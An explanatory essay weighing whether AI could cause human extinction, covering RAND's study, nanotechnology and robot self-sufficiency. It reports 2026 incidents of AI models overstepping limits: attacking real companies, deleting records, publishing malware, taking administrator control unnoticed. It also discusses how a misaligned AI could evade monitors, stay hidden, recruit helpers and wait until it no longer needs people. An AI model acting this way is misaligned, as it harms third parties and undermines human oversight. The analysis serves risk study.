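The capacity to run agents also grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. If an AGI needed ten times as much computing per copy as today's best models, continued 4.6-fold annual growth would make up the difference in about a year and a half.

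The 2026 figures therefore support Karnofsky's claim that a very large AI workforce is possible, and it could exist well before 2036. They are weaker evidence about what the workforce could do. Even the best models fell short of a human employee in Epoch AI's tests, and running a million agents doesn't help if they all get stuck at the same step.

### What AI systems did in 2026

AI models broke into real organisations' computers in 2026. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during security exercises in which Claude models had to break into an invented target. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with a similar name to its fictional target, took user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model got into several outside accounts,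 then identified its surroundings as real and stopped, but it carried on in most reruns from points in the same exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 went furthest. It published malware in a public library from which programmers download code. Fifteen systems installed the malware, and the model used login details leaked from one of them to reach a real security company's database. Along the way it needed a phone number and tried to pay for one, but it couldn't get any money and found a free way around the problem. An AI that lacks one means of acting may therefore be able to use another.

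Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When its researchers recreated part of the situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. But every incident involved a single copy working on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no coordination between copies, no attempt to hide anything and no goals beyond the task. The incidents were therefore quite unlike Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI copies act as a united workforce.

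Other organisations reported similar incidents. The AI Security Institute disclosed that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic adds that the model was Mythos 5 and that the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Falcon Internet quotes OpenAI's admission that a model from the family behind GPT-6 Astra had gained administrator control over part of the company's infrastructure without the staff's knowledge, though OpenAI later caught it.

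*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports the most striking result from a planned test. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The institute spent five months on it with the security firm SpecterOps, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said he had expected the network to hold out for much longer. No model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company until April.

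The conditions favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company's staff might notice an intruder within 15 hours and lock it out. There is also little sign so far of a surge in ordinary cybercrime. Epoch AI's polls in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident, though GPT-6.2 Astra came out only in November.

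Another of the institute's simulated attacks is closer to the physical world because it targets an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs pumps and valves. A version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 tries, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

No AI gained lasting power over a physical asset in any of these cases. No model has taken over a factory and kept it running for its own purposes, or kept a building from its owner. The real break-ins gave models access to data and accounts, and the industrial attack was a simulation. These cases are good evidence that AI can break into protected computers. How much further it could get depends on how people would respond.

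### What might stop it

Governments could get soldiers to a data centre within hours of learning that a rogue AI was inside, but they would have to detect it first and be sure enough of the danger to act. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but doubts that they would be enough. He compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people can start fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

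Shutting down AI could also kill people if hospitals, banks and power companies all depended on it, so officials would be tempted to wait for better evidence before switching everything off to stop one rogue system. Still, the threat of force is a serious constraint. An AI that acted openly while people could still manage without it would probably lose, so it would have to stay hidden or seem useful for a long time.

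Some critical systems are isolated from outside networks, and an AI can't hack into a computer it can't reach. But isolation can fail. The control computers at the Iranian uranium plant had no internet connection, so Stuxnet probably got in on a USB stick that somebody carried inside. Anthropic mistakenly thought its own exercises were isolated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) also mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

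If a site really is isolated, an AI needs help from somebody inside. This makes its task much harder, because people are less alike than computers. One software flaw may let the AI into ten thousand machines that run the same program, but it might have to recruit a different person at every isolated power station or other site it wanted to control.

Some of those people would probably notice that something was wrong and report it. If each had a 1 percent chance of doing so, the chance that nobody would report it would be 90 percent with 10 helpers, 37 percent with 100, and about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000. Helpers who saw only a harmless-looking part of the work would be less likely to report it. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, tens of thousands of people worked on uranium for the first atomic bombs, and most of them didn't know what it was for. But they trusted the government that employed them, and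 strict security discouraged them from discussing their work with each other, and an AI would find both conditions hard to reproduce.

Software can also watch for trouble, but its record is mixed. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from the reasoning that everything was simulated. The company's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch this behaviour. But Anthropic found the earliest of its four incidents about seven months after it happened, while gathering records for an outside investigation.

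Physical processes would also slow an AI down. A chip factory usually takes two years or more to build, and concrete needs about four weeks to reach its rated strength. New machines and weapons rarely work the first time, and every failed test gives people another chance to notice. Suppose an AI needs 20 rounds of tests, each lasting a month. The tests will take 20 months even if the AI plans each round in a second. If there is a 5 percent chance of discovery each month, the AI has about a 36 percent chance of finishing in secret.

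Karnofsky's scenario largely avoids this delay because people do most of the building. Over many years, companies openly build data centres and connect AI to vehicles, factories and weapons because it is profitable. An AI willing to wait would only have to gain control of those things once they existed, rather than build them in secret.

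## Whether any means could reach every person

Even an AI that could take over factories and weapons might not be able to kill everyone. As Sienicki and Sienicki note, people live almost everywhere, rely on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and may adapt when conditions change. Anyone arguing that AI would cause extinction therefore has to explain how the last few thousand people would die as well as the first few billion.

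A cause that killed 99.99 percent of the roughly 8.2 billion people alive in 2025 would leave about 820,000, roughly the population of San Francisco. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, writes that even a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave only 4,100, the cause would have to kill 99.99995 percent, or all but one person in two million. For there to be an even chance that nobody survived, each person's chance of survival would have to fall to about 1 in 12 billion, assuming everyone faced the same independent risk.

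Real survivors wouldn't be a random sample, and their location would matter as much as their number. If they were scattered evenly, a town of 10,000 would have one survivor, who might well die alone of hunger or an infected cut. But an island of 5,000 that the disaster never reached would still have families, fishing boats and someone who could deliver a baby.

Isolation also makes it harder for a second disaster to kill the survivors of the first. Someone who escaped the first because she lived on a remote island would probably escape the second for the same reason. Two disasters that each killed 99.99 percent of people would leave about 82 survivors if their effects were independent, but many more if isolation protected the same people from both.

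During the 1918 influenza pandemic, a ship brought the disease to Western Samoa, where it killed about a fifth of the population. The governor of nearby American Samoa kept ships out, and nobody there died of the disease.

### The RAND study

Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. They hypothesised that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", and tried to disprove this by working out in detail how AI might exploit nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or changes to the climate. They didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, and they asked whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

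The word "conclusively" makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A scenario that might well kill everyone, but isn't certain to, doesn't count against it, so the hypothesis could hold even if the danger were serious.

The team considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, AI might deceive the people making them, or it might gain control of the weapons without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. The nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads. If each one devastated 100 square kilometres, together they would devastate 1.2 million square kilometres, or less than 1 percent of the world's land. According to Vermeer, there also aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.

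Most of the deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from famine, because smoke would block sunlight and crops would fail. Climate scientists led by Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people this way, leaving about 3 billion alive.

RAND's finding on engineered pandemics is less reassuring. Vermeer writes that people could probably design a combination of pathogens that would kill nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread it around the world. But communities that heard about such a pandemic would shut themselves off, as American Samoa did, and the AI would have to reach them or kill them another way. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the team couldn't tell whether this was a likely extinction risk, but that it "cannot rule out the possibility".

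Greenhouse gases came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary climate change wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the plastic the world makes each year, would leave no habitable place on Earth. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", The Sociable reports, but found it unclear how AI would help bring it about.

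Unlike bombs and diseases, the gases would reach survivors without anyone having to find them. Air mixes around the whole planet, so a remote island would heat up along with everywhere else.

The main obstacle is secrecy. In 2018, scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that somebody was again making a banned chemical that destroys ozone. Researchers later traced much of the extra 13,000 or so tonnes emitted each year to eastern China. A total of 300 million tonnes would be very hard to miss, since it is roughly 23,000 times that yearly amount. Still, scientists took several years to detect the smaller release, and a gas would already be in the air by the time they detected it.

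The team also considered combinations of threats. A disease that spared a few percent of people might still lead to extinction if another attack followed, and a small, weakened population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Combining threats can make extinction more likely, but only if the second reaches people the first missed.

### What an AI would need

From the three scenarios, RAND drew up four things an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

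1. The objective of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and don't notice the plan in time.
4. The ability to keep operating without people, because it would have to deal with survivors after society had collapsed.

Vermeer writes that an AI would fail if it lacked any of the four requirements. He also thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that meets all four, perhaps without meaning to. If each requirement had an independent 50 percent chance of being met, an AI would meet all four only about 6 percent of the time. But a more capable AI would probably be better at gaining control, deceiving people and looking after itself. If those three abilities always came together, the figure would rise to 25 percent.

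AI's dependence on people might protect humanity for some time. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of disputes about AI risk, records one speaker's argument that superintelligence will arrive before AI can sustain itself. On this view, if civilisation collapsed before AI could do so, the AI would die out and some people would survive.

The first requirement is the most disputed. RAND concluded that extinction wouldn't be plausible in any of its scenarios unless someone was deliberately trying to cause it. But people who expect a misaligned AI to kill everyone mostly expect it to do so as a side effect. RAND's conclusion doesn't refute this view, because RAND only considered methods of killing people.

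An AI with no interest in people would have no reason to look for survivors. If it took over all the good farmland, billions would starve, but herders and fishermen in places it didn't need might live on. An indifferent AI would therefore cause extinction only if its projects made the whole planet uninhabitable. That would take industry on an enormous scale, and building it would give people more time to respond than a sudden attack would, provided they hadn't already lost control.

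Humanity could also die out without any killing. Critch and Tsimerman mention infertility and falling birth rates as routes to extinction that they left out of their taxonomy, and they apologise in case this was a mistake. If people stopped having children, the last person would die in about 120 years. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be roughly half the size of the last, and it would take 33 generations, or about 1,000 years, to get from 8.2 billion people to one.

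People might have fewer children if they found AI companions more appealing than partners, without any AI intending it. But the variety among people that makes it hard to kill everyone would also protect against this. Some religious communities have large families and avoid new technology, and a single community that kept having children would be enough to prevent extinction.

### An AI that can take its time

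RAND's scenarios begin with people still in charge, so the AI has to hide its plan and finish before anyone stops it. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, disputes this starting point in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It argues that those who seize power seldom kill everyone and instead show enough strength to make most people give up. In May 1940, a German air raid on Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered.

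That is about one death for every 7,800 people. At the same rate, an AI could take over the world by killing about a million people, which would be far easier than killing 8.2 billion. The Observatory argues that once the AI was in control, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

Plenty of time would make it much easier to reach the last survivors. If 820,000 people were left and the AI killed half of them each year, it would get down to the last one in about 20 years. It would never finish if it killed only 1 percent a year while births added 2 percent. But an AI that controlled the whole planet could probably kill people faster than that, and it could also stop them from rebuilding.

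Rotterdam is a weaker example than it first appears. German troops had been fighting in the country for four days, so the raid alone didn't cause the surrender. The Dutch also had reason to think most of them would survive an occupation. People who expected to die whatever they did would have little reason to give up, although an AI could lie about its plans. The surrender also left some Dutch territory outside enemy control. The government had escaped to London, and the Dutch East Indies held out until Japan invaded in 1942.

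The Observatory's reply also keeps RAND's first requirement, since it says that an AI in control could cause extinction "if desired". Control would make killing people easier, but it would also remove one of the main reasons to do it, because people who can't resist are no longer much of a threat.

On RAND's own question of whether an AI could succeed, the Observatory makes the stronger argument. An AI with complete and permanent control wouldn't need to hide anything, and it would already have the weapons and factories. But this assumes that the AI has already taken control, which is the hardest part, and that it can keep its machines running for as long as it takes to kill everyone. The reply therefore shows that the obstacles RAND describes would matter much less after a takeover, but not that they would be easy to overcome before one.

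The Observatory also complains that RAND gives no reason why a future AI would limit itself to three kinds of threat. One reader of the reply thought the fair response was to name a fourth, though the best-known candidate is a technology that doesn't exist yet.

### Weapons nobody has invented

Molecular nanotechnology means using tiny machines to build things one atom or molecule at a time. The engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. He imagined machines that could make almost anything, including copies of themselves.

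Yudkowsky described the deadliest version of this idea in *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of dangers. He imagines a superintelligence that designs such machines and gets a person who doesn't know about the AI to help make the first ones. The machines copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air, spread through the atmosphere and hide in people's bodies. They then all strike at once, so that "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead". He calls this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, because a real one might think of something better.

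If the machines worked, they would overcome most of the obstacles RAND found. They would drift to remote islands without anybody steering them, and nobody would have time to isolate themselves. Because they copy themselves, a single machine would need only 43 doublings to produce a thousand machines for every person on Earth.

But this argument depends on technology that nobody has designed, so there is no design to check. Yudkowsky relies on theoretical work by Drexler and others, which he thinks shows that such machines are physically possible, and he assumes that a superintelligence could work out how to build them.

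It would have to do so with very little trial and error. *AGI Ruin* justifies this by arguing that smarter minds can learn from less evidence. In theory, one yes-or-no observation can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so 40 perfectly chosen observations could pick one design out of a trillion. But the observations have to be relevant, and a trillion temperature readings won't reveal whether two molecules stick together.

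Yudkowsky also says that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could predict how proteins fold, and that they went quiet after Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 largely did it. Those critics were wrong, but AlphaFold 2 learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had already worked out by experiment. No comparable data exist on self-copying machines, because nobody has built one.

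Calculation can't easily replace the missing experiments. Physicists know the equations that govern atoms, but solving them accurately takes an enormous amount of computing. With one widely used high-accuracy method, the computing required grows with the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the number of atoms takes 128 times as much, and a system 100 times as large takes 100 trillion times as much. Faster methods leave things out, and often only an experiment can show whether the omissions matter. A superintelligence might find better shortcuts, or choose designs that still work when the calculation is slightly wrong, but it couldn't be sure that these worked without testing them.

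*"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, examines what happened when people tried to build such machines. It follows a group that formed in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. The group's first task was to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale a tool can't just grip the atoms and let go, so it has to form a chemical bond with them and then break it. As titotal puts it, this is like laying bricks by gluing your hand to each brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away.

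In one set of simulations, the better of two tools deposited its atoms only one time in five, though a later simulation found that it worked every time. The tools also tended to stick to each other. The group's only experimental team, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images of the surface, then switched to silicon, which is easier to work with. Moriarty told titotal that nobody had yet built even a simple three-dimensional structure by placing atoms with this kind of probe.

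Others have raised more general objections. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that mechanical fingers would be too fat and too sticky to handle single atoms. Drexler's defenders complained that Smalley had made up an unworkable design and then attacked it. *grey goo is unlikely* examines several features that might make tiny machines superior to living cells, and finds problems with them. For instance, a machine this small can't melt material as a 3D printer does, because heat spreads too quickly for one part to stay much hotter than the rest. A machine made of something rare would soon run out of it, just as a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae.

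Yudkowsky replied to titotal's post that he now prefers to say "covalently bonded" bacteria, because the word "diamondoid" made people focus on the fact that nobody knows how to build with diamond. But one commenter pointed out that diamond's great advantage was supposed to be its stiffness, which would let the machines place atoms precisely. Changing the material may sacrifice that precision. Softer machines would probably work more like living cells, with parts that drift about, steps that often fail and constant repairs.

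The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thought titotal had answered the wrong question, because decades of slow progress by a few humans are weak evidence of what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. Kokotajlo guessed that there was a 50 percent chance they could build some very powerful kind of nanofactory, but only about a 5 percent chance that it would use diamond-like material. He admitted that he had more or less made up the 50 percent.

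titotal replied that experiments would hold them back. Humans in a laboratory work at human speed, and a fully automated laboratory would take years to build. The post also doubted that there would soon be a million superintelligences, a doubt that looks weaker now than it did in 2023. Kokotajlo said they might build the laboratory in a year or two with the help of "an obedient human nation of servants". That may be true, but an AI that has an obedient nation has already won much of what the nanotechnology was supposed to get for it. His version explains how an AI might kill everyone after a takeover better than it explains how the takeover would happen.

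Secret research would be slower. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* considers whether an AI could hide its experiments inside harmless-looking ones. An AI probably couldn't do this for long, because most of what it needed to learn would be specific to nanomachines and couldn't be learned from unrelated experiments.

These objections make Yudkowsky's example look unlikely in the near future, but people disagree about how much this should reassure anyone. Commenters on the LessWrong version of *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* debated this with a story about a ship. Alice keeps saying that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. When an engineer shows that the boilers are fine, she says it will hit a sandbar instead. One commenter thought her listeners should now be at least a little less worried. Another replied that the real fear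 had always been a clever saboteur, and the boilers were only an example of what he might do.

How much less worried they should be depends on how many other ways there are to sink the ship. If the saboteur has ten independent methods and each has a 20 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 89 percent. Ruling out the boilers lowers it only to 87 percent. If he has just two methods, ruling out one lowers the chance from 36 percent to 20 percent. People usually offer their best example first, which is a reason to lower the estimate further.

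Nobody knows how many methods a superintelligence would have. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that forecasters have thought a lot about how capable AI might become, but very little about how difficult particular technologies would be to develop. It proposes that researchers choose one technology, assume a certain number of AIs with certain equipment, and estimate how long the work would take. If a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, smarter ones surely could too.

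Such estimates can be right. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuel rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. But he showed only that it was possible. The German engineers whose V-2 rocket first reached space had his equation and a great deal of money, but their first two test launches failed.

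## Whether an AI could keep running without people

Every AI built so far needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and new chips, and people supply all of them. An AI that killed everyone would therefore soon stop working, so an AI with longer-term goals would have a strong reason to keep some people alive. RAND's requirement that an AI be able to operate without people rests partly on this dependence.

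In a January 2026 essay, Cotra turned the argument into a milestone for forecasters to watch for. She calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could make copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. That would require power stations, mines, chip factories and robots as well as clever software. Even a brilliant AI wouldn't qualify if people still did the physical maintenance and there were too few robots to replace them.

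### What keeps one data centre running

Colossus 2 in Tennessee has the most computing capacity of any AI data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that the site's computing hardware can draw about 946 megawatts. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling, the site would need roughly 1,300 megawatts at its peak.

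If everyone died, the power would probably fail within days. Automatic controls balance an electricity grid from second to second, but somebody has to restart a power station that trips or clear a fallen tree from a line, and each fault puts more strain on the rest of the grid. Diesel generators wouldn't help for long, because data centres with backup fuel usually store only enough for a day or two, and running the whole site would take about 8 million litres a day, or some 260 tanker loads. The largest planned AI campuses would generate their own power off the grid, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). They wouldn't depend on grid repairs, but they would still need fuel and working generators.

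With secure power, the cooling system might last for months, but filters clog and pumps leak. Chips overheat within minutes if the coolant stops flowing.

The chips would last for years. Meta trained Llama 3, a model released in 2024, on 16,384 chips. Over 54 days of the training, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work 220 times. If every such fault permanently ruined a chip, a data centre would lose about 9 percent of its chips a year, and half of them in a little over seven years.

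Replacing a data centre's chips would require most of an industrial economy. Cotra lists mines for very pure quartz, plants that turn it into silicon wafers, and lithography machines that etch the wafers into chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced of those machines. Chip factories would stop within days of losing power and supplies, but the resulting chip shortage would take years to shut down an existing data centre.

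An AI could stretch these times by running less of itself. If one at Colossus 2 switched off all but a thousandth of the hardware, it would still have several hundred chips, and fuel that would have run the whole site for a day would last almost three years. The idle chips could replace any that failed. But a leaking pipe could still shut the AI down, because software can't tighten a valve that has no motor. An AI with ambitious goals would also gain little from running on so few chips while its diesel ran out.

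### How robots could replace people

An AI could stop depending on people if robots could do all the physical work it needs, including building and repairing more robots. An AI can also get physical work done by hiring or deceiving people, but then it still needs them.

In *The industrial explosion* (2025), researchers at Forethought argue that physical production could speed up in three stages once AI can do all cognitive work. AI would first direct human workers, which the researchers think could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots would then replace the workers, and with today's physical technology, the robots and their factories could fully copy themselves about once a year. Eventually, tiny machines might copy themselves in days or weeks.

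The physicist Damon Binder reached a similar figure for robots by a different method, which he discusses in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*. He estimated how fast the whole industrial system could reproduce itself if labour were free, using input-output tables, which record how much steel, electricity, machinery and so on each industry buys from the others. He estimated that the system would double roughly every year, even with cautious assumptions and heavy regulation.

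Both estimates assume that robots can already do nearly everything human workers do, and that the economy puts most of its output into further growth rather than things for people to consume. Everything the robots need also has to grow along with them, which is hardest for things that take a long time to build. If a chip factory takes two years to build and the economy doubles every year, a factory that opens in 2035 has to be started in 2033, when the economy is a quarter of the size. Building it would take four times as large a share of output as in an economy that wasn't growing. A self-copying economy might therefore take more than a year to double, at least until there was a quicker way to make chips.

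Manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and output had been doubling every six months, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*. If that continued, they would make 64,000 in 2026, 256,000 in 2027 and more than a million in 2028. But a shortage of precision reducers, the gears that let a robot's joints move slowly and accurately, currently limits production to about 500,000 a year. If that limit remained, the world would have about 836,000 humanoids at the end of 2028, assuming none had worn out.

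Suppose there were a million robots by then, and they could build more robots and everything else they needed. If their number doubled every year, there would be 128 million at the end of 2035 and about a billion at the end of 2038. The number depends heavily on how long each robot lasts. If each one built one new robot a year but wore out after a year, there would never be more than a million.

Living things can copy themselves faster. One reader of *The industrial explosion* points out that fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days without worldwide supply chains, and suggests using similar creatures to grow large working robots. But flies need food that something else has to grow, and nobody knows how to make them repair machines.

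### What robots can do now

Google DeepMind announced a new robot model on November 10, 2026. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes it as the company's most capable model for turning what a robot sees and is told into movements. Its best-known trial took place at Mercedes-Benz car plants in Hungary and Germany (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, iFeng). A humanoid called Apollo 2 picked metal brackets out of mixed bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed, succeeding 96 percent of the time. Apptronik, the robot's maker, said its performance dropped very little when it moved to the real line.

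This is useful work on a real production line, but it is a long way from a factory without people. A process with 20 steps that each succeeded 96 percent of the time would succeed only 44 percent of the time, unless the robot could spot and fix its own mistakes. The companies call the trial a proof of concept and haven't disclosed how many attempts the robot made, how long it ran or how fast the line moved. The task didn't include repairing the robot or the line.

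General-purpose language models can now control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested them on a simulated humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands. Each model practised a task five times, kept its notes and code, and then tried the task in ten new scenes. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks, and Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43. Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor, playing a toy piano and adding on an abacus.

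Every model could walk the simulated robot to a goal. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Maintenance is probably more like the laundry task, since it involves cables, hoses and bent or rusted parts. The simulated robot's parts also never wear out, so the test can't measure how long a real robot could work before someone had to repair it.

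Real robots are harder to control. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by Playground, a firm that evaluates them, reports that the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks on one benchmark. Each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. But the best system's odds of beating a fixed older one rose more than ninefold in three months, after rising only 2.4-fold in the previous year. Playground calculates that if the faster pace continued for another year, the best system would complete nine in ten of those tasks, in about three minutes and for $12 each. At the average pace of the past two years, it would complete about a quarter. Three months is a short period to base a forecast on, and the gap between the two projections shows how uncertain even next year's performance is.

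### Ten years or fifty

*How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a 2026 debate in the magazine Asterisk between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years and might arrive within five. Lee gives it less than a 10 percent chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

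Lee thinks robots' bodies are a serious obstacle to an AI running without people. A human hand has a great many touch sensors, heals when it is cut and can keep working for decades, while a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor won't pay for itself. He also expects companies to prefer cheap specialised machines that do 95 to 99 percent of a job, with a person doing the rest. Such an economy could be very productive and still stop if the people disappeared.

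Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. Some evidence supports her view. One roboticist told Scientific American that robots at the company Physical Intelligence insert keys and spread peanut butter using vision alone, though both tasks had seemed to require touch. Many of the recent gains in Playground's tests came from new language models rather than new hardware. By August 2026, however, Anthropic had found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, and did much better when they supervised a controller already trained to do it. These results don't address Lee's objection about wear and repair.

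Unwritten knowledge could be another obstacle. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories if everyone who worked in them vanished and only the machines and textbooks remained. He argues that thousands of workers know things nobody has written down, such as which setting stops a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do this work because it is so profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could relearn the rest by trial and error. Her first reply works best for chip factories, where demand far exceeds supply. Companies have less reason to automate every obscure supplier of valves and solvents, so her argument relies on general-purpose robots to do that work.

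Lee's forecast seems a little too slow given how quickly robots improved in the autumn of 2026, and his estimate of a less than 10 percent chance within 20 years leaves very little room for further surprises. But for Cotra's forecast of ten years to be right, robots that can't yet load a washing machine would have to take over mining, construction and repair in that time, which is a lot to expect even at the current pace.

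### An AI that waits

A misaligned AI that needed people to keep running could behave well until it no longer needed them. Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own work. The AI's dependence on people would delay a deliberate extinction by however many years that automation took.

The delay is still valuable because people could use it to detect the AI's intentions or build a better-aligned replacement. An AI that expected to be replaced before it became self-sufficient might try to seize power early and keep people alive to run the power stations.

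That possibility limits the dependence argument, because an AI needs some people but not all of them. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people now sustain the world's AI. If the number were 50 million, that would be one person in 166. Those workers would need farmers and doctors, so an AI that wanted to keep its hardware running would have to spare many more. But its need for electricity would not protect people who do none of this work, such as retired teachers in a country that makes no chips.

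An AI will probably need far fewer people long before it needs none. Cotra describes a halfway point at which a thousand unskilled workers wear cameras and earpieces, and an AI tells them what to do while robots do everything else. Lee thinks a thousand is far too few, because the remaining jobs would be scattered around the world, and a job at a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile. The number matters because an AI could coerce or bribe a few hundred people much more easily than it could control tens of millions.

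### An AI that doesn't wait

The dependence argument assumes that an AI cares about its future and understands what it needs, and either assumption could be false. An AI that wants only to make some number in its records as high as possible by Friday loses nothing if the power fails on Saturday. An AI that obeyed a person who wanted everyone dead might not care about its future either.

An AI that did want to survive could mistakenly think it was self-sufficient. Cotra expects a confusing period in which robots do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people are replaceable. If an AI's survival depended on 1,000 separate processes, and each had a 99.9 percent chance of working without people, the chance of them all working would be only 37 percent. A careful AI would test whether it could run without people first, or keep some people as insurance. But the Claude models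 that broke into real companies in 2026 had persuaded themselves that the evidence allowed them to continue, and an AI that reasoned the same way about its power supply could kill everyone and then stop running.

Dependence on people therefore makes an accidental extinction less likely but doesn't rule it out. If the AI's computers failed two weeks after its attack, it could no longer hunt for survivors, and people on an island it hadn't reached could survive. For everyone to die, the attack would have to keep working after the AI had stopped, as the long-lived greenhouse gases that RAND studied would.

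## How likely experts think extinction is

Experts have put the chance of an AI catastrophe anywhere from under 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the AI pioneer Yann LeCun at the bottom of that range and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at the top. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, estimates 10 to 20 percent.

Some of these experts are estimating the chance of extinction, while others include any permanent loss of control over the future. The list's 46 percent for Paul Christiano comes from a 2023 post, where it was his estimate of the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. In the same post, he gave only a 20 percent chance that most people would die in that time.

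### Breaking the probability into steps

A single figure also doesn't show the reasoning behind it. For a misaligned AI to kill everyone, somebody has to build an AI far more capable than people, the AI has to be misaligned and take over, and everyone has to die as a result. The chance of extinction by this route is the product of the probabilities of these three steps, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened.

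Suppose an optimist gives an 80 percent chance that somebody builds such an AI, a 20 percent chance that it then takes over, and a 25 percent chance (roughly Greenblatt's figure) that a takeover kills everyone. The optimist's estimate of extinction is then 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 4 percent. A pessimist who gives 95 percent for every step gets 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86 percent.

The pessimist's result is 21 times as high as the optimist's, but the two hardly disagree about whether anybody will build the AI. If the optimist accepted only the pessimist's figure for that step, her total would rise from 4 percent to 4.75 percent. If she instead accepted only his figure for a takeover, it would rise to 19 percent.

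In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict events, brought together 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events up to about two years ahead. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. The median sceptic gave this a 90 percent chance and the median worried participant 88 percent, according to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*.

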